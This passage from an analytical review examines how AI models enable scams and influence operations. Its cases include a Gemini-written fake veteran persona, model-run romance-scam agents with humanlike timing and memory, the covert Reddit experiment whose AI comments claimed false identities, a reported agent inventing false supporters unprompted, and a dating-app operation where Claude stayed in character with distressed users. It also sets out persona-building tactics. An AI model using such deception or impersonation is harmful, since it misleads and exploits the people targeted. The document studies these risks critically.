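Writing in the target's language can also arouse suspicion if the supposed sender would not normally use it. For *Linguistic Protection from Phishing*, Thomsen, Salemy and colleagues surveyed 400 US residents, 100 native speakers each of Mandarin, Korean, Spanish and English. Those who spoke English as a second language appeared to be at lower risk of phishing, and they were wary of emails in their native language. An email in Korean from an American bank would be unusual, whereas people in Melanesia ordinarily receive church agendas in the national language.

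Some groups test for outsiders. Nigerian scammers use the codeword "alaye" to recognise one another and avoid wasting time on fellow fraudsters. In *Victim as a Service* (2025), a model posing as a potential victim received this codeword and replied that it did not know the word. A real victim would probably not have known it either, but the same answer would have exposed a model posing as a scammer. A persona with a specific background, like the German engineer in the July 2026 hacking test, is open to more such tests than an anonymous company notice.

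A shared language probably earns trust partly because people think outsiders cannot easily imitate it. Models make imitation easy, so that trust is becoming less justified. It may also fade as people receive more scams in their own language.

### Patriot Bait

A Russian-speaking fraudster posed as an American patriot on Telegram for five years. The security company Trend Micro found the fraudster's files exposed online in May 2026, and its *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* uses them to describe this "Patriot Bait" campaign.

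His channel, which had about 17,000 subscribers, imitated supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement and followers of QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret war against a hidden elite. Its hashtags invoked military service, the constitution and gun ownership. Later, the fraudster had Google's Gemini write posts as an American veteran, in the cryptic, military style of QAnon's anonymous prophet, "Q". When he gave Gemini a news report about talks between Trump and Iran, it presented the talks as a sign that the elite was losing control.

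The channel started in February 2021 and at first mostly forwarded posts that promoted cryptocurrency schemes. From January 2023, it shared news links with QAnon keywords. The fraudster began using AI-generated images in September 2025 and then moved to fully model-written posts, apparently in early 2026.

The imitation was imperfect. At first his software posted every 20 minutes all night, until Gemini rewrote the schedule to suit someone on US Eastern time, with a pause before dawn and a greeting at 7 a.m. He also complained to Gemini that Russian slang for "bro" was slipping into the English posts. Trend Micro does not report whether any subscribers noticed the mistakes.

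There is little evidence that the model-written posts won the fraudster followers or money. Trend Micro gives no subscriber count from before the posts began. He emptied at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallet, but Trend Micro does not link the theft to a model-written post. He also cracked 29 website administrators' passwords, but this did not depend on his patriotic persona. His cryptocurrency token brought no meaningful returns, and a chatbot he had built for the same audience was not working when Trend Micro examined it.

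He ordered the imitation himself, so the model did not tailor the campaign unprompted. He probably acted for money, unlike state-backed groups that use models to run political personas.

### Whether bad grammar still protects people

Speakers of less common languages used to have some protection because few foreign criminals could write to them convincingly. Estonian, for example, has only about a million speakers, so hiring a translator was rarely worthwhile, and machine translation left obvious errors.

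Some of the errors in scam messages may have been deliberate. The University of St Andrews' *The clever reason scammers can’t spell* (2019) traces this idea to Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher. A clumsy message puts off sceptical people early, so the scammer spends time only on those most likely to pay. Scammers have less reason to include errors if a model can handle the replies without taking up much of their time.

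The strongest official evidence that the language barrier no longer protects people from scams comes from Estonia. In *A surge in scams costs Estonian people 29 million euros*, the country's Information System Authority (RIA) describes a "collapse of the language barrier" in 2025. Fraudsters had often given themselves away by using Russian or poor Estonian, but many now used fluent Estonian. Losses roughly tripled to €29 million.

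Digital Watch's *AI fuels rise in cyber scams* attributes the fluent Estonian to AI, but RIA does not. Phone scams also rose sharply in 2025, and one company lost more than €1 million after a series of calls. Criminals may have recruited Estonian speakers to make such calls, so the rise in losses is a poor measure of the effect of model-written messages.

Other authorities also describe a change without measuring it. The Swiss NCSC advises that bad writing is no longer a reliable sign of fraud, and the FBI says technology is helping criminals reach people "across more languages", according to KIRO 7's *Think you can spot a scam?* (2026).

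Proofpoint, a security company, found that 81.4 percent of the 240 million scam emails it analysed from May 2025 targeted Japanese speakers (The Sun, 2025). In The Star's *Over 80 per cent of scam emails globally targeted Japan in May* (2025), a Proofpoint employee credited generative AI with breaking the language barrier. But she also said that most scams aimed at Japan used one Chinese-language crime tool. That tool's popularity could explain much of the increase.

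Some languages may still offer protection against scams. In *What scammers still can't fake in isiZulu*, Gibson (2026) predicts that the next scam message to reach a South African phone will have perfect spelling but will almost certainly be in English. This prediction is a commentator's judgement and is not based on a count of scam messages.

Recipients' limited English can also protect them. In *Linguistic Hooks*, Menon, Vinayaga-Sureshkanth and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to 19 African refugees who had recently settled in the United States. The refugees did not interact with the emails, which the researchers attributed to limited English and little experience with computers. A fluent message in Kiswahili would remove the language barrier.

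Spelling mistakes may never have protected English speakers much from phishing. *Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 phishing cues on more than 50,000 Walmart employees, 7.22 percent of whom clicked. Preliminary survey results suggest that clicking did not differ between the five types of cue. One type in the NIST scheme is errors, which covers spelling and grammar (Jacobs and Sharp, 2023).

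Automatic filters also have trouble with other languages. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4 percent of 170 legitimate emails in English and 30.6 percent in Bangla. The published figures imply that it caught eight of nine phishing emails in English and all nine in Bangla, but that in Bangla it raised nearly six false alarms for each phishing email it caught.

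### Separating culture from fluency

Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* rated model-written phishing as less suspicious than real phishing and, on average, less suspicious than legitimate emails. But the model-written emails were both personalised and fluent, so either quality could explain the result. The Pacific trial does not isolate the effect of culture either, because both the English and national-language versions included the church agenda.

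An experiment could separate the effect of cultural references from that of fluency by keeping the request, the supposed sender and the personal facts the same in every message. Each message would be either fluent or full of translation errors, and would contain correct cultural references, incorrect ones or none, making six versions. Native speakers would first check that the references did not change how natural the text sounded. Researchers would then assign the versions at random and count clicks and reports to the security team. If messages with incorrect references did worse than those with none, an attacker unsure of the culture would do better to leave such references out. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) uses a related design for donation appeals, comparing personalised, generic and "falsely personalized" posts.

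The experiment might need a lot of people. With a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between click rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each version needs about

7.84 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

recipients. A rise from 15 to 30 percent, similar to the one for the church email, would take about 120 people per version. A rise from 10 to 13 percent would take nearly 1,800 per version, or more than 10,000 for all six, and few employers whose staff share a less common language are that large.

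## Invented senders and false supporters

An agent can invent a sender whose position makes the request credible, a person who resembles the target, or supporters who seem to agree with the sender. Psychologists have measured the effects these tactics rely on, mostly without AI. The evidence about models is thinner, consisting of a small experiment in which a model posing as a person won more trust than human partners did, a covert study on Reddit, and developers' reports on users they have caught. None of it shows how much an invented identity adds to an otherwise identical message.

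### Authority, similarity and social proof

People often defer to a sender who seems entitled to give an instruction or likely to know the facts, and do not check for themselves. *Fostering E-Mail Security Awareness* (Ferguson, 2005) describes an exercise at West Point, the US military academy, in which 512 cadets received an email about their grades from a colonel who did not exist. About 80 percent clicked the link in it. Nobody sent the same email from a sender without a rank, so the exercise doesn't show how much the title mattered. Cadets also learn to obey officers, so the effect of a title could be much smaller in an ordinary office.

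A persona that resembles the target relies on people's tendency to like those who share something with them and to find them harder to refuse. In *What a Coincidence!*, Burger, Messian and colleagues (2004) had a stranger ask students to comment on an essay. When the stranger appeared to share the student's birthday, 62 percent agreed, compared with 34 percent otherwise. Even a trivial resemblance that gives no reason for trust can therefore make people more likely to agree.

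A sockpuppet relies on social proof, the habit of treating other people's choices as evidence of what is right or safe. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) gave randomly chosen comments on a news site a single false upvote. The next reader was 32 percent more likely to upvote the comment, and its final rating was 25 percent higher on average. False downvotes had no lasting effect, because other readers corrected them.

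One persona can combine several of these effects. The invented payroll officer has the same job as Hanna Virtanen, knows the subject, and appears to support the software change by telling her it went smoothly at another town's utility. An agent created false supporters on its own initiative in the July 2026 hacking test, but people set up the deception in all the cases below.

### What a persona needs to last

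An invented sender may need only a name and a job title for one email. In a longer exchange, the target asks questions, returns to earlier subjects and notices what time of day the replies arrive. The persona then needs a consistent history, a steady voice, plausible reply times and a memory of the conversation.

Human scammers often invent a personal history that will attract few questions. A trafficking survivor interviewed for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* had posed as a successful woman in the beauty industry, partly because "most men wouldn't ask too many details". A model can invent a history like this in seconds and answer questions about it, so it has less need to choose one that discourages questions.

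Models can imitate the writing style of a real person as well as that of a type of person. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes an operation tied to an exiled Iranian opposition group. Its operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that AI was involved.

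A model on its own replies at once, never writes first and can lose track of earlier days, so it needs additional software to handle timing and memory. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* describes an agent built with separate parts for these tasks. One part summarised each day's conversation for later use, and another made the replies look like a person's and arrive with humanlike timing. A third decided whether to write first after a silence. The agent also kept regular hours.

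The agent sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself again, but participants readily accepted the excuse that it was forgetful. Because people forget things too, a persona can remain convincing despite mistakes that would seem to expose it to someone reading the transcript.

Live contact is harder to automate. A dating-app operation described by Anthropic used about one real person for every three AI personas, mainly so that somebody could make video calls and follow users on social media. This obstacle may not last. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, insiders in scam compounds said they routinely used face-swapping software for brief video calls.

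Whether a model is cheap also depends on what it replaces. The same insiders said cost was the main barrier to further automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to models. For criminals who have to pay normal wages, models would become the cheaper option much sooner.

### A week with a human and a model

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* tested whether an agent could build trust over several days and then use it. Thirty-two people enrolled, mostly from a university community, and 22 completed the study. Participants agreed to exchange WhatsApp messages with two strangers for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They believed the study was about how people form relationships online, and did not know that one of the strangers was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

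The other stranger was a person recruited from the university, with six hours of training in scammers' methods. Both followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks and had similar personas, such as a freelance software engineer from Mumbai. The conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each stranger asked the participant to install a harmless app.

The model persuaded ten participants (46 percent) and the humans persuaded four (18 percent). With so few participants, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, at 27 to 65 percent for the model and 7 to 39 percent for the humans. Because the same people dealt with both partners, the appropriate test is McNemar's, which uses only those who complied with one partner and refused the other. In the exact version of the test, the difference is significant at the 5 percent level only if all four people who installed the human's app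 also installed the model's. If one of them refused the model, the *p*-value rises from 0.03 to 0.07.

The two requests also differed. The model recommended a productivity app, while the humans recommended a puzzle app and gave a different reason for it. Some participants may simply have found the productivity app more useful.

The evidence on trust is stronger. Participants rated their overall trust in the model higher (*p* = 0.007), and emotional trust and feelings of connection also differed clearly. The differences in how reliable they found their partners and in a scale of online trust were less certain (*p* = 0.08 and 0.09). One participant called the model "a very good listener".

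The model probably won more trust partly because participants talked with it more. They sent it 70 to 80 percent of their messages, at least twice as many as they sent the human. An automated scam would have the same advantage, since a model can keep up a full conversation with every target. But the experiment cannot show whether the model would still have won more trust with an equal number of messages.

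Professional scammers might also have done better than the human partners, as the researchers acknowledge, because the partners did this as part of their ordinary jobs and lacked the scammers' months of practice. The result therefore supports the claim that a model can do the trust-building work, but it is much weaker evidence that a model does it better than a criminal group's staff.

Some participants briefly suspected the model, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all decided it was human. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been a model, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight. Choosing between two known candidates is also much easier than suspecting a new acquaintance without warning.

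Installing a free app is a much smaller commitment than handing over savings, and seven days is short for a scam that can take months. In real operations, however, the person who builds the trust usually doesn't take the money, and insiders said that senior staff take over for that stage. An agent would therefore only have to build trust until then.

The researchers interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff worked on first contact and trust-building. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish drafts, translate and suggest replies. None reported a scam in which a model did all the trust-building. These accounts are good evidence that scammers use models as assistants, but the paper's expectation of full automation is a forecast.

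### The Reddit experiment

r/ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. A poster who reconsiders because of a comment awards it a "delta". In April 2025 the moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had been posting AI-written comments there for months without telling anyone.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own extended abstract, covers comments on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. Models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, another model chose the best, and a researcher reviewed it before it went online.

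| Condition | Basis for the comment | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post alone | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The post and its author's inferred traits | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | The post, using a model trained on comments that had won deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human comparison | Ordinary comments by users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

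For the personalised comments, a model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. This raised the success rate by only 1.2 percentage points. If the groups were about equal in size, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 10.

The Decoder gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. That rate, 7.7 percent, is lower than any of the three in the abstract, probably because the two counts cover different things. The abstract excludes deleted posts, which reduced the sample from 1,061 posts to 478. It also credits a comment with any delta awarded in the discussion that followed it, while the larger total probably includes the accounts' follow-up replies. Excluding more than half of the posts could have biased the results if people were more likely to delete a post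 after certain kinds of exchange.

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts claimed to be, among others, a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The counsellor has professional authority, while the other two speak from supposed experience, which readers cannot easily dispute.

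The abstract does not mention these identities, so it is unclear whether the researchers requested them or the models invented them to be more persuasive. In either case, a researcher approved every comment in a review meant to exclude harmful or unethical content.

The reported rates do not show whether the false identities helped, because the researchers did not assign them at random. Comparing the comments that claimed an identity with those that did not would not show this either, because the models may have claimed one mainly on subjects where personal experience matters, and people may change their minds more or less readily on those subjects. To isolate the effect, the researchers would have had to post the same argument with and without the claimed identity.

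The community-aligned condition comes closer to testing similarity, because its model had learned to write like successful members of the forum. It won about half as many deltas as the other two. But this condition also used a different model, which may have learned weaker arguments along with the style, so the result does not show that sounding like a member is a disadvantage.

The comparison with humans also favours the models. They skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and submitted the best of 16 drafts, while the human figure includes every direct reply to a post, however hasty. A tougher comparison in the paper's abstract uses experts, defined as active users who had already earned at least 30 deltas. Generic comments had a higher success rate than about 96 percent of these experts, and personalised comments had a higher rate than about 98 percent. The models were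 therefore very persuasive by the forum's standards, but "six times as persuasive as humans" exaggerates the gap.

The users had not consented to the experiment. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the moderators called it "psychological manipulation". A statement quoted in *A case for ethical and transparent research experiments* says the researchers also wronged the marginalised groups whose members the AI impersonated, and damaged the forum as a place for civil debate. The objection to impersonation would hold even if every user had consented, because invented testimony makes it harder for real survivors to be believed.

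An ethics committee reviewed the study in April 2024 as one of four planned studies, and it was the only one that used AI bots, according to Swissinfo. The committee warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions were not legally binding, a university spokesperson told 404 Media (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*). Reddit banned the accounts and made formal legal demands against the researchers.

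The university stood by its approval of the study, but the principal investigator received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers decided not to publish a paper. In Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the university says they made that decision of "their own accord" and that the committee intends to review such studies more strictly.

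### What developers have caught

Reports from Google and Anthropic are better evidence of what deceivers attempt than of how often they succeed. The companies can see what people ask their models to produce, but usually not whether the result fools anyone. They also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic describes the cases in its 2026 report as the most notable rather than typical.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes two state-backed groups that used Google's Gemini to prepare false identities. APT42, an Iranian group, gave the model a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would draw the target into a conversation. UNC2970, a North Korean group that often poses as corporate recruiters, used it to research defence and security companies, including specific technical jobs and their salaries. Such details would make a false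 recruiter sound better informed, but Google does not report how many targets replied. Google had seen no breakthrough in what such groups could do.

Another North Korean scheme requires personas that last for months. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes operatives who used Claude to invent careers, prepare for job interviews and then do remote technical work for foreign companies. About 80 percent of their Claude use was consistent with already having a job. They also asked for help with professional messages and workplace customs.

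Anthropic concluded from such requests that the operatives could not write basic code or communicate professionally without AI. That inference is reasonable but not certain, because competent programmers also ask models for help with simple tasks. The claim that some worked at Fortune 500 companies comes from public reporting. The FBI estimates that the scheme earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but Anthropic (2025) notes that the scheme began before language models, so the total cannot be credited to AI.

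The 2025 report also covers a Telegram bot that helped romance scammers write messages and advertised Claude as its "high EQ model" (emotionally intelligent). The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users, which indicates demand for the service but not how many people those users deceived or how much money they took.

Anthropic could observe the targets' side of the conversation in the dating-app operation. A studio in China ran more than 20 apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 per person. Users had to buy credit to keep talking after using up their allowance.

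People talked to the personas at length, though Anthropic does not say how many paid. Some users began to suspect a bot, and the operators' software tracked them. The operators' instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and Claude could not see the payments in the conversations. In a few cases, users disclosed serious illness or distress, and Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

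Sockpuppets are easy to produce in large numbers, but the 2026 report suggests that getting real people to notice them is much harder. A French advertising agency used Claude to help run about 70 fake news sites, with invented journalists, matching accounts on X and more than 250 other accounts to comment on the articles. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, most of which attracted little visible interest. A platform sold by a company in Istanbul managed about 1,000 fake accounts aimed at Malaysian politics. Its dashboard showed millions of views for one official, but Anthropic could not verify the figures, and the operators could set how many artificial views a target received.

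Anthropic rated eight influence operations on a scale from one to six, where one means the content stayed within a single community on one platform. The highest score, a four, went to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic that broadcast its content through a local radio station with an existing audience.

These failures are weak evidence of what a sockpuppet can do against one person. Social proof works only if someone sees the apparent agreement. The false upvotes on the news site went to comments that real people were already reading, whereas a network of fake sites has to find an audience first. An attacker already corresponding with Hanna has her attention and needs only one or two convincing supporters.

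## Whether personalised arguments change more minds

Personal data seems to make a model's arguments only slightly more persuasive. In the largest set of experiments, with nearly 77,000 people, it added less than half a percentage point to an average shift in opinion of about nine points. A smaller, widely cited experiment seemed to show a much bigger gain, but the researchers corrected its most important comparison in September 2026, and the corrected result is inconclusive. Unlike the phishing trials, which measured actions, these experiments measured opinions, and tailoring can affect one much more than the other.

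### Opinions and acts

Researchers usually measure a change of opinion by asking people how strongly they agree with a statement before and after they read a message or talk to a model. They compare these people with a control group who read or discussed something else. Actions are simpler to record, because a person either clicks, signs or pays, or does not. Researchers often report both results in percentage points, but a five-point change of opinion may mean that everyone moved five points along a scale from 0 to 100, while a five-point rise in a click rate means that five more people in every hundred clicked.

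People can comply with a sender's request without changing their opinions. For example, Hanna Virtanen, the invented payroll officer, can open a link about new software without changing her mind.

Research on persuasion often mixes changes in opinion with changes in behaviour. The seven studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) measured outcomes ranging from attitude change to compliance rates, and some only asked people how effective a message seemed. Such ratings are a poor substitute for measuring either opinions or behaviour. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments on charitable giving in which an agent's emotional language or apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy, but did not consistently change what they gave.

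Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both opinions and actions in two experiments with 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom. Models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro talked to people for about seven minutes and tried to get them to sign a real petition with their name and email address. The share who signed was higher than among people who had a neutral conversation, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

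The versions of the conversation that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, though with so few combinations the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. Other results also suggest that changing opinions and winning signatures work differently. Telling the model to use facts was among the best ways to increase support for a petition but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

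Changes in opinion also fade, unlike a payment that has already been made. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with a model moved opinions by 12.9 points at first, but the effect was only 1.9 points (95 percent interval 0.4 to 3.3) when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026.

### Debating GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people took part in ten-minute debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another person or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers divided the topics into three groups by how strongly people felt about them, which made 12 conditions with 50 debates each.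 They assigned sides at random, and participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal data.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
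| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2 percent is the combined effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 personal data. The effect of the data alone is the difference between the first two rows. The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), but Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) attributes that figure to a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 48.7 percent increase in the odds, with an interval from −2.9 to +127.6 percent (*p* = 0.07). The researchers now say they cannot conclude from this comparison that personalisation helped.

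The experiment was too small to answer the question. Judging by the width of the interval, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if personalisation raised the odds by at least about 84 percent.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) misreads the headline figure of 81.2 percent as the advantage of a persuader with personal data over one without. Its own experiment could not test for that advantage, because the researchers personalised every persuasive text.

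More than half of the gap between GPT-4 with personal data and human debaters came from people moving away from their human opponents' positions. In the working paper *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), people who debated a human moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent on the five-point scale, while those who debated GPT-4 with personal data moved 0.14 points towards it. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have persuaded themselves by arguing their assigned side.

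### Why 81 percent is not 81 percentage points

An 81.2 percent increase multiplies the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), by 1.812, so a probability of *p* becomes

1.812*p* / (1 − *p* + 1.812*p*).

If 20 percent of the people who debate a human end up agreeing with their opponent at level 4 or above, their odds of doing so are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 1.812 gives 0.453, which is a probability of 0.453/1.453, or 31.2 percent. This is an increase of 11.2 percentage points, but a different starting percentage would give a different increase.

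| Share reaching the level after debating a human | Share after debating GPT-4 with personal data | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.8% | 6.8 points |
| 20% | 31.2% | 11.2 points |
| 50% | 64.4% | 14.4 points |
| 80% | 87.9% | 7.9 points |

Whatever the starting point, the increase never exceeds about 15 points.

Salvi and colleagues also give the figure of 64.4 percent, but they use it to compare two people, one debating a human and the other debating GPT-4 with personal data. GPT-4 is the more persuasive opponent in 64.4 percent of such pairs, excluding ties, which can be common on a five-point scale. The confidence interval runs from 55.8 to 72.3 percent.

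The corrected estimate for personal data alone means that if half of the people who debated GPT-4 without the data reached a given level of agreement, 59.8 percent would reach it with the data. The interval runs from 49.3 to 69.5 percent, so the data could have helped a lot or not at all.

### What larger experiments found

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write political messages for individual people, using details those people had just supplied. The messages were persuasive, but not significantly more so than ones GPT-4 wrote without the details. Announcing the study, the University of Oxford (2024) suggested this may be because even the best models of the time could not always reproduce the range of opinion within narrow demographic groups. That would make it hard to tailor a message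 to, for example, a 60-year-old nurse.

In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with critics that this result does not show that personalisation is useless. They had tested one model and one way of prompting it, and they thought better methods might make personalisation more persuasive.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in the United States, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on school education with 1,819. GPT-4 sent people a single message, either general or based on their survey answers, or held one of two kinds of conversation with them. Each approach moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. The personalised message did not do significantly better than the general one, although the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about two points.

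A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), could detect a smaller effect. The researchers had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and tested three ways of using personal data. They gave some models the person's initial opinion and their explanation of it. They trained others on conversations combined with such explanations and nine personal details, such as age and party. In the third method, a separate model used all this information to choose the most promising of several draft replies.

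Personal data added 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method added more than one point in any experiment. The table compares this with other ways of making a model more persuasive, with confidence intervals or *p*-values in brackets.

| Change | Added shift in opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) |
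| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.32 (*p* < 0.001) |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 (*p* < 0.001) |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their post-training, the stage in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. This difference affected persuasion about eight times as much as using personal data did.

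This small effect is consistent with the debate experiment. Multiplying the logarithm of an odds ratio by √3/π gives an approximate effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. This converts the corrected estimate from Salvi and colleagues to 0.22 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.45. If the standard deviation of opinions on the 100-point scale is about 25 points, 0.43 points is roughly 0.02 standard deviations, which lies inside that interval. The larger study estimates the effect more precisely than the debates, which left its size very uncertain.

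Some experiments favour tailoring. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) used ChatGPT to rephrase political advertisements to suit readers' personalities, and the tailored versions were slightly more persuasive. The 0.43 points also suggest a small advantage.

### Models that remember their users

Experiments from the past year have used newer models and longer contact, but they have not changed the picture much.

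In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. They asked people who already used AI to bring a summary of their preferences from their old assistant so the new one could take them into account. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

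Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (interval 0 to 0.069). The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations (interval 0.31 to 0.41), about ten times as much.

The chatbot had few chances to argue, raising the policy in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations, and four in ten people never saw it do so. But Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert arguments moved even the people who received them by only 0.068 standard deviations. Passing remarks are probably much weaker than a sustained argument. The chatbot's sentences about the policy came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

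The experiment shows that an assistant may not change people's minds even when they have used it for weeks and it has access to their preferences. It does not measure the effect of personalisation, because all three groups could bring their preferences.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned each person to a model that had access to their earlier conversations, a summary of their survey answers, or no information about them. People's sense of closeness to the model and their views of its competence and usefulness changed mainly with repeated use rather than with personalisation, but personalisation affected some attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information. The researchers did not test whether the model could change anyone's opinion on an issue,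 so the result is only indirect evidence about persuasion.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* has the advantage of measuring what people did. Participants read a post from each of six cancer charities, then divided a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. GPT-4.5 or human writers had written the posts for a general audience, for people who shared the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, or for people unlike the reader. In the first experiment, with 658 people, posts matched to the reader did not raise significantly more than general ones. In the second, with 642, matched posts received 13.7 percent of the bonus and general posts received 11.1 percent, a difference that was statistically significant but came to only about a quarter of a cent per post.

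In the second experiment, readers rated the model's general posts and those written for people like them almost equally persuasive, at 4.94 and 4.93 out of 7. Posts written for people unlike them scored 4.55. A general appeal is therefore safer when the model might misjudge its reader.

A long record of interactions with a user might help an agent persuade them more than a list of traits such as age and political party. *MERIT* (2026) describes a design for an agent that talks to the same user over several years and records past conversations, the user's current level of trust, which strategies have worked, and how the user makes concessions. Such an agent would learn how that person responds, which it could not learn from their age and party.

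None of these experiments gave a current model memory of some people but not others and then compared how far the two groups' opinions moved. The best estimate is therefore still 0.43 points, although it comes from models available by May 2025.

### Why one good argument can serve most people

*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) cites evidence that microtargeted messages are rarely more effective than sending everyone the single most persuasive message. Tailoring can help only if different people respond best to different arguments and the persuader can tell which argument suits whom.

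Even perfect tailoring adds little when one argument is already close to the best for every group. Suppose argument A moves nurses by 10 points and farmers by 8, while argument B moves nurses by 7 and farmers by 9. If the two groups are the same size, using A for everyone moves people by 9 points on average. Giving nurses A and farmers B raises the average to 9.5, a gain of only half a point, because A works almost as well as B on farmers.

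This gain shrinks if the campaign gives some people the wrong argument. If it does so for a share *m* of each group, the average becomes 9.5 − 2*m*, so tailoring is no better than using A for everyone once *m* reaches a quarter.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, fairly objects that a persuader with personal data has more options than one without, so the better question is which kind of personalisation helps most, and by how much. An ideal persuader could ignore any data that did not help, but real models have to guess, and the experiment with mismatched charity posts shows that a wrong guess can make a message less persuasive.

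The strength of factual arguments may explain why arguments that aren't personalised work so well. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a 0.30-point shift in opinion. At that rate, one or two more claims would shift opinion as much as using all the personal data. The same claim about a policy's cost can be used on a nurse or a farmer, and it need not be true. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

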